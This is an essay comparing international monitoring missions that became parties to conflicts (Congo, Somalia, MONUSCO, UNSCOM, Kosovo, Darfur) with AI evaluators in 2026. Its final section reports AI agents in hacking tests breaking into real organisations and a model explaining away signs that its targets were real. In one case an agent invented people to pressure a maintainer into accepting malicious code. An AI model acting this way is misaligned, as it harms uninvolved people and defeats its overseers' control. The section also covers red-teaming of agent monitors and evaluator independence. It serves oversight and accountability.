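An evaluator that has to defend its marking is close to a dispute but has not joined it. Some international missions have joined the disputes they were sent to monitor. When critics say that such a mission "became a party", they may mean any of three things.

A mission is legally a party to an armed conflict when its forces take part in it. Its soldiers must then follow the laws of war, and their opponents may lawfully attack them. A mission is seen as a party when at least one side treats it as the enemy's helper, rightly or wrongly. It is a party in practice when its work changes who wins.

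A mission can be any one of these without the others. If an army secretly taps the radios of unarmed monitors and uses what it hears to find the enemy's guns, the monitors are helping it win, though they are not fighting and the other side suspects nothing. If the other side hears a false rumour of such tapping, it may attack monitors who have helped nobody. A UN battalion that only guards a refugee camp may be a lawful target because another battalion in the same mission is on the offensive.

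Missions have got into these positions by using force, by passing on information, and by depending on one side for transport, safety or news.

### Congo and Somalia: from presence to combat

The UN sent troops to the newly independent Congo in July 1960, at its government's request, after the army mutinied and Belgian soldiers intervened. In August the Security Council promised that the force would not "be a party to or in any way intervene in" any internal conflict, or be used to influence its outcome.

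The promise lasted about a year. Katanga, a mineral-rich province, had seceded with the help of Belgian officers and foreign mercenaries, and UN troops fought its forces in September 1961. That November the Council authorised the UN troops to use "the requisite measure of force" to detain and deport the mercenaries, as Sheeran and Case (2014) note in *The Intervention Brigade*, a study of the legal problems of UN combat. More fighting followed in December, and a UN offensive at the turn of 1963 ended the secession, the kind of conflict the UN had promised not to influence.

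In Somalia, fighting between the UN and one of the factions began with a weapons inspection. In March 1993 the Council gave a new UN operation, UNOSOM II, the power to disarm the factions by force. On 5 June Pakistani peacekeepers went to inspect weapons stores belonging to the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid, one of them at his radio station. Militiamen ambushed the peacekeepers and killed 24. The next day the Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including arrest and trial. UN and American troops spent the summer hunting Aidid and his lieutenants. In early October American soldiers under separate US command raided a house in Mogadishu, and 18 of them and several hundred Somalis died in the ensuing battle. The Council suspended the arrests in November.

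Aidid's militia regarded the UN as an enemy. But a Belgian military court held in 1997, in a case against two soldiers accused of mistreating a Somali child, that the UN had not legally become a party to the conflict. Ferraro, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains that the judges set a high threshold, which required UN troops to have conducted permanent, widespread and structured combat operations against armed groups.

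Ferraro objects that nothing in the laws of war gives UN forces a higher threshold than anyone else. When troops fight a rebel group, the usual conditions are that the group is organised and that the fighting is intense enough, judged by factors such as the number of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of people who flee. Ferraro's argument is stronger, because the laws of war protect prisoners and bystanders, who need that protection just as much when the soldiers are UN troops.

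*The intervention brigade within the MONUSCO* (Arai-Takahashi, 2015) names Congo and Somalia as the two most prominent cases in which the UN could not obtain the host state's consent. The description fits Somalia, which had no functioning government to ask. It fits Congo less well, because the government had invited the force, although the authorities in Katanga had not.

### The Force Intervention Brigade

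Twenty years later the UN Security Council ordered UN troops to attack. In November 2012 a rebel group called M23 captured Goma, a city in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while troops from the UN mission there, MONUSCO, offered no resistance. The Council's *Resolution 2098 (2013)* of 28 March 2013 gave MONUSCO an "Intervention Brigade" of three infantry battalions, an artillery company, and a special forces and reconnaissance company.

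The brigade could carry out "targeted offensive operations", alone or with the Congolese army, to stop all armed groups from expanding, "neutralize" them and disarm them. The Council did not define "neutralize". Sheeran and Case show that a soldier could read the word narrowly, as making an enemy temporarily ineffective, but conclude that in a text about offensive operations it covers capture, detention and killing. The Council named M23 and several other groups, and added "all other armed groups".

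The Council kept some limits on the brigade. It authorized the brigade for an initial year, under MONUSCO's force commander and within the mission's existing ceiling of 19,815 troops, with "a clear exit strategy". It also declared that it was creating the brigade "on an exceptional basis and without creating a precedent" or prejudicing the agreed principles of peacekeeping.

The UN Security Council (2013) voted unanimously, but one member afterwards stressed the need to protect the impartiality of MONUSCO's military component. According to the UN summary of the debate, Argentina thought that enforcing peace required more than a week of negotiations, while Britain said the UN had entered "new territory".

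The clause against precedent could reassure governments that disliked the idea, but it could not bind later Councils or change how the laws of war apply to soldiers who attack. The brigade became a precedent anyway. The Council renewed it a year later with few changes, and France's ambassador said the idea had worked and could be a model. In 2016 the Council created another special unit, inside the UN mission in South Sudan, mainly to protect the capital. The Council was still renewing the Congolese brigade ten years after the first vote.

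The same resolution required MONUSCO to monitor an arms embargo, partly with drones, and to report on soldiers and weapons crossing the eastern border. Its civilian staff were to monitor human rights abuses. So reports on M23's weapons and conduct came from the organisation that was attacking it. This gave the rebels an easy way to dismiss the reports, even if they were accurate.

### When peacekeepers count as civilians

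Most peacekeepers are soldiers, and many carry rifles, but attacking them is normally a war crime. The International Criminal Court (2010) explained why in a decision on Bahar Idriss Abu Garda, a Sudanese rebel leader. Its reasoning has five steps.

1. The judges decide whether the mission was a peacekeeping mission in accordance with the UN Charter. They look for the consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence. A regional body such as the African Union can run one.
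2. If it was, its members have the protection from attack that civilians have.
3. They lose that protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities or in combat-related activities. Examples include joining an attack, carrying weapons close to the fighting, and sending military information for a fighting side's immediate use.
4. They keep it if they use force only in self-defence.
5. Vehicles and buildings lose protection if they make an effective contribution to one side's military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage.

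The example about information matters most to unarmed monitors. They could become lawful targets by radioing rebel positions to a pilot about to bomb them. Including the same positions in a monthly report probably would not make them targets, because no commander can use that information immediately.

The court borrowed from the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which had ruled on a similar question in March 2009. In May 2000 rebels of the Revolutionary United Front had attacked UN peacekeepers and taken hundreds of them captive. To decide whether the victims had civilian protection, the judges considered seven things:

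- the Security Council's resolutions on the mission;
- the mission's role and practices during the conflict;
- its rules of engagement and orders;
- its weapons and equipment;
- its dealings with the parties;
- any use of force between it and them;
- the nature and frequency of that force, and the conduct of the victims and their colleagues.

The resolutions, rules and orders are matters of wording, while the other factors are facts about what the mission carried and did. The Council had authorised these peacekeepers to use force to protect civilians, but the judges found that the peacekeepers had kept their own protection from attack, and convicted the rebel commanders on trial.

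The Abu Garda case concerned a rebel attack on an African Union mission's base at Haskanita in Darfur, in western Sudan. The attack, on 29 September 2007, killed twelve peacekeepers and severely wounded eight, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Bahar Idriss Abu Garda*. The base's armed protection force could fire only in self-defence. The judges found substantial grounds to believe that the people and equipment at Haskanita had civilian protection, though they dismissed the charges against Abu Garda for lack of evidence. The International Criminal Court (2011) adopted the same findings in the case against two other commanders, Abdallah Banda and Saleh Jerbo, and sent both men to trial.

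The rule on self-defence is the weakest part of this law. African Arguments' *Two Legal Issues in the Context of the Abu Garda Decision* (2010) points out that the UN uses "self-defence" more broadly for its peacekeepers than the laws of war do. UN troops may claim self-defence when they defend their mandate, which can mean fighting for a road or a town.

Ferraro adds that if force used in self-defence never counts, UN troops can become a party to the conflict only by starting the fight. A rebel group could attack a base every night for a year and meet heavy fire each time, yet there would legally be no armed conflict between the group and the UN troops. He argues that repeated clashes should count once they are intense enough, whoever began them. The peacekeepers under attack would lose legal protection, because shooting at them would no longer be a war crime in itself. But otherwise judges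 would have to apply peacetime rules to what everyone on the ground can see is a war.

### Did all of MONUSCO lose protection?

The Intervention Brigade began offensive operations in August 2013 with attack helicopters, long-range artillery and snipers, without relying on a claim of self-defence. Hardly anyone denied that it was a party to the conflict. The dispute was about whether the other UN troops in the country, who had no orders to attack, were parties too.

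Pakistan, which supplied many of the MONUSCO troops outside the brigade, argued that they kept their protection because the Council had given the brigade a separate task. The UN's lawyers and the ICRC disagreed. They thought MONUSCO's whole military component had become a party to the conflict, because it was one force under one commander, with shared emblems, bases, transport and communications. The UN Secretariat had never before publicly acknowledged that peacekeepers were a party, even in Congo in the 1960s or in Somalia. The ICRC thought MONUSCO was a party even before the brigade arrived, because its troops had taken part in offensive actions in 2006 and 2012.

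Another question was how long UN troops who join a conflict remain open to lawful attack. Under a bulletin that the UN Secretary-General issued in 1999, the laws of war apply to UN soldiers while they are "actively engaged" as combatants, and only to the extent and for the duration of their engagement. The ordinary view, which the ICRC holds, is that a force that joins a conflict remains a party between battles. If a battalion attacks a rebel camp on Monday and escorts a food convoy on Tuesday, the rebels may lawfully attack it only on Monday under the bulletin, but on both days under the ordinary view. The UN's lawyers accepted that MONUSCO's troops did not regain protection between operations.

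Pakistan had a fair complaint, because its soldiers had volunteered for one job and the Council exposed them to the risks of another. But the rebels had to judge by sight which soldiers they could lawfully shoot at, and every UN soldier wore the same blue helmet. An M23 spokesman said in May 2013 that the UN should keep the two kinds of troops in separate areas. The request was reasonable, though M23 had an obvious interest in confining its enemy. When M23 fighters shot at an unarmed UN helicopter on a reconnaissance flight, UN officials condemned them, though the crew could have gathered information for the brigade's next attack. Sheeran and Case think the Council might have been able to set up the brigade so that the other troops stayed protected, but it did not.

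MONUSCO's civilian employees remained civilians, but many worked on bases that the brigade also used and where displaced people sometimes sheltered. The rebels could lawfully attack such a base if the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. The troops may also have lost a separate protection under a 1994 convention on the safety of UN personnel. The convention excludes any enforcement operation in which "any of the personnel" fight as combatants, so the whole force could lose this protection because one brigade fought. That loss is less certain, because the exception refers to the law of international armed conflict and the war in Congo was mostly internal.

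Some Council members were surprised when the UN's lawyers explained all this to them at a retreat in April 2013, a month after the vote. In August a Tanzanian soldier became the brigade's first casualty. Arthur Boutellis of the International Peace Institute told The Global Observatory that peacekeepers who engage in combat become legitimate targets, and that M23 had said so. Another article there criticised a statement in French that called a killing "meurtre", or murder, when the victim may have been a lawful target. Congolese law could still treat it as murder, since it gives rebels no right to fight the government or its allies.

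The ICRC and the UN's lawyers had a second argument, which would apply well beyond the brigade. MONUSCO had been giving the Congolese army direct logistical and tactical support. Under what Ferraro calls the "support-based approach", an international force becomes a party to a conflict if four conditions hold: the conflict is already under way in the country, the force takes actions related to the conduct of hostilities, it does so in support of one party, and it or its government has officially decided to give that support. Intelligence work or help with planning may be enough, even if the force never fires a shot.

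Gill, a professor of military law, rejects the approach as "both untenable and unsuitable", partly because he finds no legal rule behind it. Sheeran and Case concede that no treaty contains it, though they find it logical. Without a rule like it, a UN officer could choose the targets for a government's artillery and still claim protection as a civilian. But the approach also makes almost any close cooperation with a host army risky, and UN missions usually have to cooperate with the host.

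The brigade helped end M23's 20-month insurgency in November 2013. The United Nations' *2013 Round-up* credits the larger UN presence with helping to make this possible, and international pressure on Rwanda, which supported M23, also contributed. Paddon Rhoads argues that UN forces in Congo had in effect become one warring party among many, which made it harder for the UN to broker peace. M23 resumed fighting in late 2021 and took Goma again in January 2025.

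### UNSCOM and American intelligence

Even unarmed weapons inspectors can help one side, because they see things that its spies want to see. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave the inspectors the right to go anywhere but did not give them satellites, spy planes or code-breakers. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane for it.

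Because Iraq was hiding evidence, UNSCOM began secretly intercepting Iraqi radio traffic in 1996, with help from several governments' intelligence services. It wanted to learn how security units moved documents and equipment before inspections. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings might also reveal how they moved him.

Scott Ritter, an American inspector who helped run this operation, resigned in August 1998. He later said publicly that the United States had taken control of the eavesdropping that year and that UNSCOM no longer saw much of what was collected. In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. The State Department acknowledged helping UNSCOM with intelligence but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied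 that it had spied for anyone. Kofi Annan's spokesman said the Secretary-General had no evidence of such spying.

In March the *Post*, citing American officials and documents, reported that in a separate operation American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. If the report is right, Butler's denial could have been sincere. Rolf Ekéus, his predecessor, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspections to learn about matters outside the mandate, including Saddam Hussein's movements.

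UNSCOM's interceptions and the American help with them are well documented. The evidence for the hidden equipment is strong but comes mainly from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Some also claim that American planners used what inspectors had learned to choose targets in December 1998, when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The strikes hit the headquarters and barracks of units that guarded the president, and inspectors had visited some of these sites. This makes the claim plausible, but the planners also had satellites and informants, and nobody has published a record linking a particular target to an inspection.

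UNSCOM did not fight, so it was not legally a party to the conflict. But Iraq had treated it as an American instrument for years, and expelled its American members in November 1997. The inspectors left Iraq hours before the American and British bombing began in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. Reports in early 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq gave Iraq's accusations a factual basis, though Iraq had things to hide and would have obstructed honest inspectors too.

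A year later the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 of December 1999 required its staff to be international civil servants subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The Council wanted them recruited from as many regions as possible, and the UN paid their salaries with money from Iraqi oil sales. A UN panel had recommended that information flow only from governments to inspectors, and Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, adopted this as a rule. He would take tips about where to look, but governments would get nothing in return except his reports to the Council.

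UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, and nothing comparable to the UNSCOM revelations has emerged about it. One drawback of its rules was that some experienced UNSCOM inspectors did not return. The rules also governed only the inspectors. UNMOVIC could refuse to hand over a recording, but it had no means of searching its own equipment for devices that a skilled intelligence service had hidden there. The United States decided to invade before the inspectors had finished, and UNMOVIC's independence gave it no power over that decision.

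### The Kosovo Verification Mission

In October 1998 the OSCE agreed with Yugoslavia to send up to 2,000 unarmed verifiers to Kosovo, where government forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, an ethnic Albanian rebel group. The verifiers were to check that all sides kept the cease-fire the Security Council had demanded, and to report violations.

Yugoslavia consented under threat, as NATO had authorised air strikes three days before the agreement. NATO aircraft also monitored Kosovo under a separate deal and coordinated with the verifiers on the ground. The alliance stationed troops in neighbouring Macedonia to rescue the verifiers if necessary. Everyone knew that the verifiers relied for their safety on an alliance that was threatening one of the sides.

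On 15 January 1999 Serbian police and Yugoslav soldiers attacked the village of Račak while the mission's verifiers watched from nearby high ground. The next day the mission's head, the American diplomat William Walker, went there with journalists and saw many of the 45 dead. That afternoon he called the killings a massacre and a crime against humanity, and accused the government's security forces of committing them. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, later recalled that Walker had phoned him from the scene.

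Walker had good reason to report immediately what he had seen, and he had some grounds for naming the security forces, since his own staff had watched them attack. But within a day he had also assigned blame and given a legal verdict, before anyone had examined the bodies. Yugoslavia said that the dead were rebels killed in combat. In March, two months after Walker's statement, a Finnish forensic team reported that it had found no sign that they were anything other than unarmed civilians, but it left the question of a massacre to criminal investigators. Its report supported most of what Walker had said.

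Yugoslavia ordered Walker to leave, then suspended the order. At the end of January Western governments and Russia summoned both sides to talks at Rambouillet, in France, where Yugoslavia rejected the proposed settlement. The verifiers left on 20 March, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia four days later without the Security Council's authorisation.

A year later, *The Sunday Times* alleged that CIA officers had worked among the verifiers, given the Kosovo Liberation Army training manuals and military advice, and left it satellite telephones and navigation equipment when the mission withdrew. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed intelligence sources. Walker denied being part of any such plan but said the CIA could have placed people in his mission without telling him. The United States had chosen its own contingent, so he had little way to check.

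The verifiers were not belligerents, but Belgrade saw Walker as an enemy. Their effect on the outcome is harder to judge. The killings at Račak shocked Western governments and strengthened those who wanted to bomb. But NATO had already drawn up plans, put aircraft in place and threatened to use them, and the killings would probably have become known without Walker because journalists were there too.

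### Depending on one side

A mission may lose one side's trust by living too close to the other, even if it passes on no secrets. The African Union base at Haskanita housed a representative of the Sudanese government, Captain Bashir. Under the original arrangements for monitoring the Darfur cease-fire, observer teams included people from both the government and the rebel groups, so that each side could check the other's claims. But after several rebel factions rejected a peace agreement in 2006, the African Union excluded them from the cease-fire commission, while the government kept its place.

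In September 2007 rebels visited the base and accused Bashir of informing the government about their activities. They demanded that he leave at once, and the mission flew him out the next day. One witness told prosecutors that the rebels had threatened to turn their guns on the base if the government attacked them again. The rebels also restricted the mission's helicopter flights, and its staff cut back their work in the area. Some of the men who joined the attack at the end of the month later said their commanders had told them that the African Union was informing the government of rebel positions.

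The suspicion continued after Bashir was removed. The monitors were legally civilians, and the court had evidence that he had left well before the attack and that nobody had replaced him. But the rebels still could not confirm from outside that the leak had stopped, if there had ever been one. It would have been safer to house neither side's representatives in the camp and to meet both at an agreed place. The Sri Lanka monitors also lost one side's trust, in their case because of ties to their own governments.

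The UN mission in Mali depended for its safety on French troops, whom the Security Council authorised from 2013 to come to its aid if it faced an imminent and serious threat. Those troops were also fighting jihadist groups that attacked the UN. The Strategy Bridge's *The United Nations in Mali* argues that supplying target information for French or regional air strikes made the UN a party to the conflict. Ferraro's approach could support this if the UN had officially decided to give such help, while Gill's would not. The article does not identify a strike that used UN information, so its account of how people saw the mission is stronger. It reports that people saw the peacekeepers as agents of a corrupt government, and that the peacekeepers could put little pressure on that government because their task was to restore its control. Despite the mission's closeness to the government, Mali's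 military rulers told it to leave in June 2023.

Missions can depend on one side for news without noticing. If a government's press office calls monitors within minutes of every rebel attack and the rebels have no press office, monitors will reach more of the government's dead while the evidence is fresh. Each report may be accurate, but together they make the rebels look worse than they are. Monitors can partly correct for this by recording who told them about each incident and sending patrols to places nobody has called from.

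### The mandate's wording or the states' conduct?

A drafter can test each case by asking whether different wording in the mandate would have kept the mission from becoming a party if the states involved had behaved the same way.

A separate force would clearly have helped in the case of the Force Intervention Brigade. The Council ordered an attack on armed groups, and UN troops carried it out. If the brigade had had its own commander, bases and emblem, the rest of MONUSCO might have kept its protection. The mission's support for the Congolese army would still have been a problem, at least for those who accept Ferraro's argument.

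Somalia is nearly as clear a case. The Council told peacekeepers to disarm the factions, which made a clash with the strongest faction likely. After an ambush killed 24 peacekeepers in one day, the Council sent the rest after one man's militia. It could have asked for a criminal investigation instead, though few governments would have settled for that after losing so many soldiers.

In the Congo in the 1960s, the Council rightly began by promising not to influence the outcome of the conflict, but gave up that promise under pressure. Belgium had helped Katanga to secede, mercenaries were fighting for it, and the Congolese government wanted the UN to end the secession. The promise would have been hard to keep in any case, because with nearly 20,000 UN troops in the country, leaving Katanga alone would also have influenced the outcome, in Katanga's favour.

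The written protections for the monitors at Haskanita were sound, and the attackers ignored them. But the drafters had given the parties places on the observer teams, and the African Union then let that arrangement become one-sided.

In Iraq, the conduct of states mattered most. UNSCOM's mandate did not allow governments to use inspections for their own spying, but the Security Council made such spying easier by giving inspectors a difficult search and leaving them to borrow the staff and equipment for it. UNMOVIC's rules show that better wording can reduce dependence on borrowed staff and equipment, although the rules did not bind the intelligence agencies that had misused UNSCOM.

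In Kosovo, a clause requiring a forensic examination before anyone named a culprit would have delayed Walker's accusation until mid-March, about a week before the bombing. The delay might have made the mission look fairer in Belgrade. But NATO was already threatening to bomb when the first verifier arrived, and the OSCE had no power to withdraw that threat.

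## How AI evaluators are drawn into what they examine

Like armed monitors, AI evaluators can become part of the events they examine. In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during tests meant to measure how dangerous the models were. One evaluator took on work to improve a developer's models as well as assess them, and OpenAI dismissed three employees in a dispute involving outside evaluators. Attackers also targeted METR, which holds confidential information about several rival developers.

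### Tests that reached real organisations

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators often give it a capture-the-flag exercise. They hide a piece of information, the flag, in a simulated computer network and tell the model to retrieve it. They usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for attacks, to see what it can do without them. If someone has left the simulation connected to the internet, little prevents the model from attacking someone else's computers.

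Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, builds these simulations for the largest developers. In 2026, models from four of these developers reached the internet from Irregular's simulations and got into the systems of real organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem with one of its own tests in July.

| Models | Who built the test | Who ran it | Internet access | First made public |
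|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Irregular, with a prompt from Anthropic | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | By mistake | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models | Irregular | Irregular | By mistake | 4 August |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Meta and Irregular | By mistake | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini | Irregular | Irregular | By mistake | 18 September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | AISI | On purpose | 4 August |

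Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of who did what in an Irregular test. Irregular built the simulated networks and invented the companies in them. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had properly checked this beforehand or was monitoring the runs closely enough to notice. In the most serious case, Claude got into the database of a real company that happened to have the same name as the invented target.

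OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 past runs. Anthropic identified three incidents on 24 July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January.

When rival developers share an evaluator, one mistake can affect them all. Anthropic told the evaluator Irregular about its incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also mistaken a real website for an invented target, according to OpenAI (2026). Google's incidents dated from May, but it confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. Google's reason for not confirming them earlier was that the break-ins had done the companies no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

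Such accidents are rare enough to be hard to spot. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But the firm runs thousands of simulations before each release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and Irregular ran 5,000 simulations per release, the chance of at least one incident would be about 39% for one release and over 99% across ten.

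The organisations involved described the fault differently. Willison (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring, and how it authorises tests with weaker safeguards. Those questions were reasonable, because Irregular could not have tested a model without safeguards unless the developer had agreed. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

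An auditor would not accept an account like Irregular's from a developer. Irregular wrote that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had already said that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also gave no total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the account.

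Anthropic's first explanation was too lenient on its models. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself within six weeks, but the first public explanation came from one of the two companies that had set up the test.

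AISI designed, ran and supervised its July test, so it alone was responsible for what went wrong. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

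The agents had been doing this for three days when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour, though OpenAI says AISI did not tell it until 3 August. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

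AISI and Irregular both defend realistic testing. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do, and it is better to discover deceptive behaviour before release than after. This is a good argument for running such tests, since Anthropic's ordinary checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. But the software maintainer and the companies whose systems the models entered never agreed to take part, and an evaluator cannot take much credit for discovering something by accident.

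AISI will now require its staff to justify internet access each time and will monitor tests as they run. Irregular has cut off access entirely until it has a new process, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Either step would have helped, but a mandate should also say who sets the boundary of a test, who checks it, who watches the runs and who can stop them. If both companies are responsible for the boundary, each may assume the other has checked it.

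When a test causes harm, whoever set it up should not make the final judgment about why. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, and AISI also intends to have METR review its July test. METR runs its own tests too, and an initial scan found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. If a later scan finds such evidence, METR will also need an outside investigator, and it will be hard to find one that doesn't depend on the same developers.

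### When advice becomes self-review

Goodfire's engagement at OpenAI could leave it judging models that it has helped to repair. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might make another offer, which makes it awkward for Goodfire to criticise.

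Nearly all evaluators give some advice, and most of it does not harm their independence. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which staff spent three weeks attacking a developer's systems for monitoring its own agents. The first was at Anthropic, and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. The staff found new weaknesses in both exercises. The developers could use these findings to improve their monitoring, but METR's reputation did not depend on any particular repair.

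Suppose an evaluator stages 40 attacks and the developer's monitor misses 12 of them. If the evaluator only reports the number, it can repeat the test next year with no stake in the result. If it also recommends keeping better logs, it will have a small stake in showing that better logs helped. If it writes the monitor's new detection rules and the monitor still misses 5 attacks the following year, it has to report its own failure.

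A drafter can therefore ask whose mistake a bad result would reveal. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it recommended a deeper investigation of whether the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic still had to design the investigation, so METR can judge the result without judging its own work. It is also fairly safe for an evaluator to check whether a developer followed its recommendation, but much harder for it to be objective about whether the recommendation was any good.

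Self-review can mislead even an evaluator who has no vanity. Suppose a model has 100 faults and an interpretability tool can detect 80 of them. The developer repairs those 80, the evaluator runs the tool again, and it finds nothing. Readers may take this as evidence that the model has no faults, but it still has the 20 that the tool cannot detect. The more a developer uses a tool to repair its models, the weaker the evidence from a clean result on the same tool. Finding the remaining faults requires a different method.

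OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of four assessors in a programme that it connected to the White House Accord. The accord distinguishes a company's internal checking team from its outside auditor, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers is closer to the internal team's. Goodfire's defenders can say that findings are useless if nobody acts on them, and that researchers who help to repair a model will understand it better than those who only grade it. The other three assessors could also examine the repaired models. This defence is persuasive as long as nobody counts Goodfire's work as an outside check. OpenAI could solve most of the problem by calling the engagement advisory and having another organisation judge the results.

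Irregular may face a similar conflict over standards. It plans to publish a white paper on how to run cyber tests safely, and OpenAI expects to take part. Irregular has learned a lot from its mistakes, and its advice will probably be useful. But if the white paper becomes the industry's standard, Irregular will have helped write the rules for judging its own tests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, *The Wall Street Journal* first reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

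OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that an investigation had found that all three of the safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the statement. The leaders said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, and that the researchers were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. They gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

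Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

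In an open letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They also denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's newer, harder-to-monitor model designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

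These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it more than company policy allows, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against its critics. OpenAI has not published the evidence an outsider would need to judge the accounts. The three also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October and signed a new agreement with the company in November.

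The dismissals may have harmed evaluation even if OpenAI was right about all three. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who has heard this may answer an evaluator's questions accurately but briefly, without volunteering anything more.

Disputes like this also put the evaluator in a difficult position. METR knows what Korbak told it, but saying publicly that he had revealed nothing secret would mean taking his side against a company whose cooperation it needs. If it says nothing, he loses his best witness. And if he did reveal something he shouldn't have, METR now holds information that OpenAI never meant to give it.

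OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, since METR also works with Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer that cannot discipline people for leaks will probably let evaluators see less. But employees need to know what counts as a leak before they talk. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four test incidents lets METR speak to employees and permits those employees to share confidential information. A mandate can give this permission in writing, list the subjects that remain closed, such as release dates, and name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The developer should then show that part of the mandate to its staff so that they know they are allowed to talk.

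Rules are harder to write for information that the evaluator did not request. Suppose an engineer mentions a log file that only four people know about. If the evaluator asks for that file by name, the company can easily guess who talked. Requesting all the logs from that month would protect the engineer better but require more reading. The evaluator should also treat the engineer's remark as a lead until it has seen the file, since a well-meaning employee can be wrong.

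Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI deal with part of this problem. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms protect the company against rumours, but when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what someone has said. Apollo would do better to look for independent evidence first, at least when few people could have been the source.

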